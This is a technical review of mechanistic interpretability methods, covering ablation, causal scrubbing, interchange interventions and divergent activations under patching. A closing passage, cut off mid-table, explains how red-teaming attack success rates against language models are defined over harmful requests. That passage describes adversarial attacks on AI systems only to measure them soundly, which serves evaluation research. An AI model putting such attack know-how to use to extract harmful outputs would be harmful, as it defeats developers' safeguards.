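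A sample supports claims about percentiles better than claims about the worst case. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The maximum has no such guarantee, and the million sampled pairs may not include the worst one. Their list of objects for the indirect-object task had only eight entries, so it omitted almost everything people give each other.

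### Is optimal ablation the canonical choice?

Li and Janson argue that their best constant is, in a certain sense, the canonical way to measure a component's importance. They start from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without this component? The replacement must then carry no information about the current prompt, and among all such replacements the tester should take the one that does the least damage. For prompts $x$ from a task distribution $D$, this is the constant

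$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L(M(x,a),\,M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the normal output, $M(x,a)$ the output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ a measure of the difference.

They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement, such as a resampled value, is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

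For example, suppose a component outputs 0 on 60% of prompts and 10 on the other 40%, and the later layers output "yes" if the value is above 3. Replacing the value with its mean, 4, always produces "yes", which is wrong on 60% of prompts. Resampling produces the wrong answer 48% of the time. Using zero, or any other constant up to 3, produces the wrong answer 40% of the time, which is the minimum. Li and Janson attribute the error above this minimum to "spoofing", where the replacement gives the later layers false information as well as removing the true information. Spoofing accounts for 8 of resampling's 48 percentage points of error and 20 of the mean's 60.

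On the indirect-object task, spoofing seems to account for most of the loss that the usual ablation methods measure. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to the one from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both resampling and mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched prompts, which is a practical advantage because they are hard to construct for broad behaviours.

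The proof establishes which replacement value suits the paper's question, but not that every tester should ask that question. The answer also depends on $D$, on $L$ and on the use of an average. If "Mary" were the right answer in 90% of the prompts, a constant that favours "Mary" would do little damage, and the heads that choose between names would look unimportant. A tester concerned with the worst prompts would generally need a different constant. Optimal ablation fixes only the replacement value, which is one of the six choices that define an ablation.

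Nobody can calculate $a^*$ exactly, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. To test a whole circuit, they fit a constant for each component whose connections they cut. Each constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply what differs between prompts, but it can supply what they have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. A good score then shows that the circuit works with the help of fitted constants. Testing whether the circuit can produce that common part by itself requires a different replacement. An engineer who plans to delete a head to save computation should replace its output with zero, because the deleted head will add nothing to the running total that later layers read.

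## Causal scrubbing and its resampling rule

In an ordinary ablation test, the researcher decides which activations to replace and what to replace them with. Causal scrubbing derives both decisions from a dataset and a written hypothesis about the network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They complained that researchers usually designed ablations ad hoc, and that ablations tended to show which components matter but not what information those components process.

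### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

To use the method, a researcher draws the network as a graph of computations, then draws a simpler graph whose nodes compute features a person can understand. A mapping pairs each node of the simple graph with a node of the network. The mapping does not specify how the network encodes a feature, so the algorithm can't check the encoding directly. Instead, it relies on the fact that if a network node represents only a certain feature, its value on one input should be interchangeable with its value on any other input where the feature has the same value.

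Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further node, C, are irrelevant. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input:

```
scrub(node n, input x):
    if n is the input node: return x
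    draw a random input r from the dataset
    for each parent p of n in the network:
        if p is relevant to n under the hypothesis:
            draw x' from the inputs that agree with x on p's feature
            value[p] = scrub(p, x')
        else:
            value[p] = p's ordinary value on r
    return n's output, computed from these values
```

Suppose $x$ is (5, 6, 7). Node D should represent "true", so the algorithm draws another input with at least one of its first two numbers above 3, say (8, 0, 4). On that input, A should represent "true" and B "false". The algorithm draws a new input for each of these nodes, such as (9, 1, 2) for A and (2, 3, 8) for B, and takes C's value from a random input. When it computes A, it also takes the second and third numbers from a random input, because only the first is relevant to A. Node D ends up with values from several unrelated inputs.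 If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should stay the same.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs, each starting from a random $x$. Chan and colleagues report it as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss after someone shuffles the correct labels among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. The score can exceed 100% or fall below 0%, and Chan and colleagues warn that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

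One reason for caution is that shuffled labels are a very weak baseline. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, where both answers are equally common. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, is 0.056. With shuffled labels, the loss is 2.31. A model that ignores the question and gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, which counts as 72% recovered. If scrubbing instead leaves the original model as confident as before, the model has to be right about 85% of the time to reach the same 72%.

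### Why the replacement comes from another input

Chan and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a component might not matter. In the stronger sense, nothing uses its activations, so replacing them with any values, even huge ones, wouldn't affect the output. Researchers usually mean only that the activations carry no task-relevant information about the current input. Later layers may still rely on the activations having their usual range and variation, which resampling preserves.

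The component may never produce zero or its mean in normal operation. Training has not shaped the model's response to such values, so the effect on performance is unpredictable. For example, a model that predicts a quantity might happen to give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then improve performance on data where the model tends to guess too low, but worsen it where the model tends to guess too high, which would make the component look useful.

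A constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The network normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this backup, so performance hardly drops and M2 looks irrelevant. A resampled value doesn't trigger the backup, so performance drops, showing that the network uses M2. Li and Janson would reply that part of that drop comes from spoofing, in which the resampled value gives later layers false information.

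### Maximum entropy

Chan and colleagues also show that their swaps follow from the general principle of maximizing entropy, a measure of unpredictability, under constraints. They prove that scrubbing preserves the joint distribution of the features entering each node of the simple graph, and that it uses the highest-entropy distribution of inputs that does so. Scrubbing therefore keeps the relationships that the hypothesis treats as relevant and makes everything else as independent as possible.

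Suppose two input bits, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in the dataset, with 0 and 1 equally common. The pair then has 1 bit of entropy. Under the hypothesis that only $a$ matters, scrubbing takes $b$ from a separate random input. This raises the pair's entropy to 2 bits, and half the time the network has to process unequal values, which never occur in the dataset.

The theorem determines the intervention distribution only once the researcher has fixed the dataset and both graphs, including how to group the irrelevant values. For example, a node might receive two irrelevant values and work properly only if they are equal, as they always are in the dataset. The node keeps working if both values come from the same random input, but breaks if they come from different ones. By default, all irrelevant values entering the same node come from one random input. Chan and colleagues consider other groupings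 reasonable and treat them as tests of slightly different hypotheses. They advise against sampling every irrelevant value separately, partly because dividing the same network into different nodes would then change the samples.

### The same hypothesis on different datasets

A network that outputs $a$ XOR $b$ (1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal) shows how much the verdict depends on the dataset. The hypothesis is again that only $a$ matters. Scrubbing keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with its value from a random input, so the output stays the same exactly when the old and new values of $b$ are equal. If $b=1$ in a share $p$ of the dataset, this happens with probability

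$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

The next table also gives the loss recovered, $(1-2p)^2$, for the case where $a$ is 0 or 1 equally often and independent of $b$, the correct label is $a$ XOR $b$, and the loss is the share of wrong answers.

| Share of inputs with $b=1$ | Outputs unchanged | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 36.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |

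The network and the hypothesis are the same in every row. If $b$ is always 0, the hypothesis passes perfectly. It also passes perfectly if $b$ is always 1, although the network then outputs the opposite of $a$.

The perfect scores are correct in Chan and colleagues' terms, because the method tests an explanation of behaviour on a particular dataset. Chan and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which respond to both exact and inexact repetitions. The choice of dataset determines whether an explanation has to cover both. A pass therefore doesn't show that the explanation holds for the network in general. If $b$ marks a condition that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, 99.8% of outputs stay the same, and a hypothesis that leaves the condition out passes a 99% threshold.

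The choice of distribution matters even for a fixed dataset. When $b=1$ in 5% of inputs, the maximum-entropy rule gives 90.5% agreement. But the hypothesis allows any replacement for $b$, and always choosing the opposite value would change every output, reducing agreement to 0%. The rule averages over the allowed swaps and doesn't measure the worst case.

### How false hypotheses pass

Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that a hypothesis that passes is a good one. One weakness is that the score compares average losses, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a parcel's correct delivery time is a base time plus or minus one day, depending on the weather, and the two cases are equally common. A model takes the weather into account but always answers three days too long. To test the hypothesis that the weather is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces the weather with that of a random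 delivery. The error is then three days in half the cases, one day in a quarter and five days in a quarter. The mean error is still three days, so the loss recovered is 100%, although half the answers have changed. With squared error, the average loss would have risen from 9 to 11.

A reader raised a similar case in the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, the appendix to the published version. A network computes the sine of its input, and a researcher evaluates it on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing turned the sine into a cosine, the average squared error could stay the same. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones instead.

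The authors replied that the choice of loss determines which question is being tested. Average squared error on these data is suited to explaining why the model does as well or as badly as it does, while explaining why it computes a sine requires measuring the distance from a sine. They also argued that comparing outputs wouldn't expose every omission. If a network computes $\sin x+\sin x-\sin x$, a hypothesis with a single sine component reproduces the output exactly but misses the two parts that cancel. Comparing outputs would also require the hypothesis to explain random noise in the model's answers, which may be of no interest. They agreed that a hypothesis that does well on one measure and badly on all the others has probably overfitted to that measure.

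Scrubbing can even make a model look better than it is. In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, a model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that it can't compute. Half the inputs are in easy mode and half in hard mode:

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average score of 0.25. Now suppose we test the false hypothesis that the model guesses in easy mode but answers correctly in hard mode. Scrubbing can swap any two inputs with the same hypothesised output. So in half the hard cases, it brings in an easy input on which the model guessed the required bit, and the score is 10. The average rises to 5 in hard mode and falls to 0.25 in easy mode. The overall average is then 2.625, more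 than ten times the true score. In a larger hypothesis, a surplus like this could hide the omission of something that matters.

Rewriting the graph can also produce a surplus. If a model's output contains a random error $e$ with variance $\sigma^2$, rewriting it as $e/2+e/2$ doesn't change what the model computes. But if scrubbing then draws the two halves from different inputs, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/4+\sigma^2/4=\sigma^2/2$, and the scrubbed model looks more accurate than the original. Chan and colleagues allow rewrites because many natural hypotheses need them, but call them one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

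Other hypotheses pass because they are not specific enough. A hypothesis with a single node labelled "sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses, because all correct methods give the same output. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but their score does not reward specificity. They present the method as a test of whether an interpretation is faithful, rather than whether it is informative.

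A very detailed feature causes the opposite problem. Suppose a node supposedly stores the exact length of a text, and the dataset contains 1,000 texts, each of a different length. No other text matches the original's length, so the algorithm leaves the node unchanged and the claim passes untested. Rounding the lengths would allow swaps but would test a coarser claim. For numerical features, the authors suggest writing the activation as the value the hypothesis predicts plus a remainder, then resampling only the remainder. If the prediction is poor, the remainder carries important information, and performance should suffer.

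The appendix also proposes a defence against many of these failures, but acknowledges that probably no efficient method could reject every false explanation. An opponent may add details to the hypothesis, and each addition rules out some swaps. If the score then changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the hash game, the opponent can add the mode, which stops swaps between easy and hard inputs and brings the score back to 0.25. In the XOR example with $b=1$ in 5% of inputs, adding $b$ raises agreement from 90.5% to 100%. But if $b$ is always 0 in the dataset, adding it changes nothing, so the omission goes undetected. The appendix also offers no way to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network in incompatible ways.

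### Comparison with interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing within a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. The theory's main tool is the interchange intervention. A researcher sets matching nodes in both models to the values they would have on another input, then checks whether the two outputs still agree.

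In the three-number example, take the input (1, 0, 7), for which D should represent "false". If we copy in A's value from (5, 0, 7), the simple model's output changes to "true", so the network's output should change too. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs disagree on A's feature. As Geiger and colleagues explain, causal scrubbing uses the simple model only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore tests whether the network's output stays the same when it should, while interchange interventions can also test whether it changes when it should.

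This difference can decide whether a false hypothesis passes. Suppose a network keeps a copy of the whole input in each of two nodes, A and B, and reads its answer from B. The hypothesis is that both nodes hold the whole input, but that the answer comes from A when they differ. If the dataset has no duplicate inputs, scrubbing cannot make the two nodes differ, so the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention on A alone would expose the mistake.

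Scrubbing is also stricter because it treats each path through the network separately. If one node feeds two later nodes, each can receive that node's value from a different input, whereas a standard interchange intervention gives both the same value. Scrubbing can therefore test more combinations, though the number of paths can grow very quickly with the depth of the graph.

In the general theory, the researcher must supply a distribution over inputs and interventions, and causal scrubbing is one rule for doing so. Geiger and colleagues' restatement of the algorithm, as written, changes that rule by drawing replacement inputs from all possible inputs instead of the dataset, with a new draw for each irrelevant connection. If $b$ is always 0 in the dataset but can be 1, and all possible inputs are equally likely as replacements, the hypothesis that only $a$ matters scores 50% instead of 100%.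 Geiger and colleagues also count how often outputs match and treat this as equivalent to measuring retained performance, but in the delivery example only half the outputs match even though performance is fully retained.

### Circuits that fail the test

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. The OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other node held at its mean activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar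 overall performance. The circuit for quotation marks needed 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Causal scrubbing requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues tested a related property by restricting each node to two values, and the circuits kept working on only some tasks. Some nodes have more than two meaningful values, such as one each for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so a circuit can fail this test even if its interpretation is correct. Causal scrubbing also requires that irrelevant nodes can take random values from the training data. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

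They nevertheless argue that mean ablation loses little, and answer each of the original objections:

- Unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and even then they should harm performance much more often than help it.
- Unpredictable effects probably make the scores noisier and lower on average, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
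- If the model relies on variation outside the circuit, a further check reduces the risk of missing it. Ablating the circuit itself and leaving everything else intact severely damages performance.

The difficulty with random values weakens the first answer, because random values would do no more harm than means if a circuit didn't depend on the other nodes. The second answer is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but the search algorithm selected these circuits because they did well under mean ablation, and such a search can exploit any replacement that happens to help. The further check can also fail. In the dropout example, suppose someone claims that the circuit consists of M1 and M3. With M2 set to zero, the network switches to M3 and still performs well. Ablating M1 and M3 instead damages performance because M1 is essential, so the wrong circuit passes both tests.

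Gao and colleagues also defend mean ablation by comparing it with activation patching between matched prompts. In one task, a Python variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model has to choose the operation that suits the variable's type. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching gave better scores but less complete circuits. This is a good argument against matched pairs but not against causal scrubbing, which can draw its replacements from prompts with other variable names.

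Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. For one circuit, though, they have evidence that doesn't depend on any replacement value. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they gave the complete model long nested lists, it closed them with too few brackets, as expected. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error.

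## Interventions that put a model into unnatural states

Causal scrubbing takes every replacement value from a real run of the model, but the values together can form a state that no real run produces. The same can happen within a single activation when a researcher replaces only part of it. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and on ordinary inputs the pair always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Replacing the second number of the first pair with that of the second gives (1, 1). Each number occurs on an ordinary input, but the pair is 1.41 from zero, outside the circle.

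Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a condition under which swapping individual coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural one. They assume the natural states form a convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Some swap will then leave the region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The theorem doesn't show how often swaps leave the region, or whether the model's output changes when they do.

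A model in an unnatural state may give the expected answer through a pathway that it doesn't use in ordinary runs. A researcher would then wrongly count that answer as evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class that the intervention is meant to produce. Divergence is harmless for many claims if later computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ be that later computation and $X$ a set of natural states. The changes that $\psi$ ignores form the behavioural null-space:

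$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\}.$$

If the rest of the network uses only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 does not change the network's output, however unusual the new pair is.

Divergence can be pernicious in two ways. It can activate a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural states but influences the output under the intervention. It can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which has no effect in some contexts but alters the output in others.

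Grant and colleagues illustrate the hidden pathway with a small network that reads four numbers and has three units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$

$$u_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The network answers A if the units' sum is positive and B otherwise. Mean-difference patching is meant to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the two classes' average states, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

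| State | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $u_1,u_2,u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states removes this false success. It also removes the second success, even though the second patch used only $u_1$, which is active on a natural A state. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A states, and the network answers B there, so an average of natural states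 need not behave like any of them.

They then add a third answer, C, which the network gives when a separate context signal is strong enough. On natural states, the threshold for this signal is at least 1.25, but after the patch on the first B state, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weak signals would not notice the change.

Whether a hidden pathway is a problem depends on the claim. Any route may be acceptable if the claim is only that an activation can be used to control the answer, but a claim about how the model normally reaches the answer must be tested through the route the model normally uses.

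### Divergence in common methods

Grant and colleagues measured how far activations in language models diverge from natural ones under three kinds of intervention: mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features, and the intervention replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one. DAS learns the directions in activation space that carry a variable, then swaps the activation along those directions between inputs. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average movement that turns one cloud of points into another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. This distance includes both harmless and pernicious divergence, so the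 result doesn't invalidate findings from these methods.

To reduce divergence, they add a penalty when training DAS. For each intervention, they average natural activations that have the intended values of the relevant variables. If $\hat h$ is the altered activation and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is this average, the penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|_2^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|_2\,\|h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|_2}.$$

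In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of interventions that gave the intended answer. On an artificial classification task, a version restricted to the directions that matter cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept that share above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to new classes. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence correlated with better transfer ($R^2=0.73$), but the runs used three different losses, which may explain part of the correlation.

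Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The penalty also uses an average of natural states as its target, and such an average gave the wrong answer in the small network above.

### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. The paper's toy network stores its input $x$ as $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero.

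Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, so the patch adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if we had copied $h_3$ from the input of 5.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the two names, one in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

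| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the running total, by contrast, removing the part of the direction that the name mover heads don't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues expect such false successes to be common, because any MLP between two components that communicate a feature probably contains a suitable direction. They found a stronger one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

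Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They show that $h_3$, the supposedly genuine direction in the toy network, fails the same test. Removing the part of $h_3$ that the output ignores leaves only 20% of its effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By the same calculation, the mixed direction keeps 40%. If we rescale what remains to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, both directions keep their full effect, so neither version of the test identifies $h_3$ as the genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

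Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the running total changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, but the MLP direction changed it in only 4.2%, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift of almost half the logit difference is a large effect for one component. In a second experiment, on factual recall, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

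The result with random weights is good evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the MLP has learned. Neither side measured how often this misleads researchers.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

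$$a=\max(0,\ u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set $b$ above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot x$ past $b$ switches the unit on.

The planted units acted on the output either directly or through one existing neuron, 64 neurons, or 128 neurons that each stayed within their natural range. With 128 neurons, only the combination of values was unnatural. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" after nouns such as "king", or between a singular and a plural verb.

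Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. They counted a success as wrong-mechanism if switching off the planted pathways flipped the answer. They then tested whether various measures could distinguish these cases from genuine successes. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover all four models.

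| Measure | Gender, single units out of range | Gender, all in range | Verbs, single units out of range | Verbs, all in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

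The first two measures use only the activation that the intervention changed. Local-PCA distance is how far that activation lies from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. On the gender task both measures score below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation change the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. They chose how strong to make the pathways, and weaker ones might give a different result.

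Liu and Chen's own detector records the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every neuron clamped to its range. If the model's preference for the answer shrinks a lot, the answer depended on unnatural activity. This worked well when single neurons went out of range. Liu and Chen acknowledge that the test is almost circular for newly added units, because clamping those units to their natural value of zero is nearly the same as switching them off.

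Clamping was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range. It worked better in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task when the later activations were first moved onto a surface fitted through nearby natural states. On the gender task, clamping with this added step still scored only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2.

DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways, because its training rewards any direction that gives the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with pathways that pushed single units out of range, the pathways supplied most of the preference for the answer in 81% to 100% of its successes, so a high success rate was not evidence about the normal mechanism. On the verb task, the pathways supplied most of the preference in at most about 7% of successes in GPT-2, which has a strong normal signal for that task, but in up to 76% in Qwen.

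### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical margin between the two answers in a natural run. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious, and none of those in Qwen were.

The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen. It had to avoid the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the main directions of natural variation. On the verb task, it worked on only 6% of examples, and about 30% of those successes were suspicious (49 of 154 when it avoided one main direction, and 47 of 155 when it avoided four). In Pythia-6.9B, the version that avoided one main direction had 2,232 successes across three tasks, and none was suspicious.

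Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and later layers may react to the clamping itself. The rates elsewhere are low, but the threshold can miss wrong mechanisms. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units went out of range, but at most 2.6% when all units stayed in range. A rate near zero is therefore good evidence against pathways that push single units out of range, but almost none against pathways that keep all units in range.

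### Staying close to natural states

A rule that interventions must stay close to the natural distribution is incomplete unless it specifies where in the network to measure closeness. Researchers often measure it at the point of intervention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for instance, reports that altered activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. That similarity, together with effects that appeared only at a specific position, is reasonable evidence that the intervention didn't generally disrupt the model, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which trains a diffusion model on activations to keep interventions near natural ones, has the same limit.

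Measuring closeness to natural states downstream of the intervention works better. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for pushing later MLP activations away from those states. On the gender task with pathways visible in single units, the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, as at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the pathways.

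Applied strictly, a rule against unnatural states would forbid some useful tests. Suppose component A outputs $a$, normally 0, and component B copies it, so that $b=a$. One hypothesis is that the model's output is $b$, and another is that it is $b+a(b-a)$. If we replace A's output and let B recompute, $b=a$ and the extra term is zero. If we replace only B's output, $a=0$ and the term is again zero. The hypotheses differ only if we set both outputs to a combination that never occurs naturally, such as $a=1$ and $b=3$, where they predict 3 and 5.

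Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem and look for it in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In these models, replacing one component at a time never missed an interaction completely. But in 171 of 185 runs, replacing two together made the predicted interaction show up more than ten times as strongly, measured by its mean square. They also tested one connection in the indirect-object circuit directly. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% in the median run, which a researcher could learn only by making the combined change.

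Which activations count as natural also depends on the base distribution. Liu and Chen estimated natural ranges from the same templated prompts they used for the interventions. A pathway that is inactive on sentences about kings and keys may be active on other text, and the clamping test would then flag a mechanism that the model uses in deployment.

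## Attack success rates and the attacks they average over

Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the prompts of ordinary use. In an adversarial evaluation, or red teaming, testers try, as attackers would, to make a system do something its developer wants to prevent. They often report an attack success rate, which depends on the attacker's goals (usually a list of harmful requests), the method of transforming each request, the system's settings, the judge, and the rule for combining several attempts at the same goal.

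An attack success rate usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and achieve 60 of the goals exactly once, the rate can be 60% even though only 1.2% of the 5,000 attempts worked.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "probabilistic threat model" for the three things that define the quantity behind the rate: the success criterion $s$, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. For a single attempt, the quantity is

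$$\alpha=P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(\tau(x)),x)=1\big],$$

where $L$ is the system and $\tau$ transforms the request $x$. Testers can't observe $\alpha$ directly. They have a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a fallible judge in place of $s$.

Two attack success rates support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. In a medical trial, for example, nobody would compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity. Confidence intervals, such as those for certified bounds over prompts, can't correct for a failure of either condition.

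### Two systems with a rate of 10%

Suppose two systems both have a one-attempt success rate of 10%. In system A, every request succeeds with probability 0.1 on each attempt. In system B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Aggregation rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 10% |
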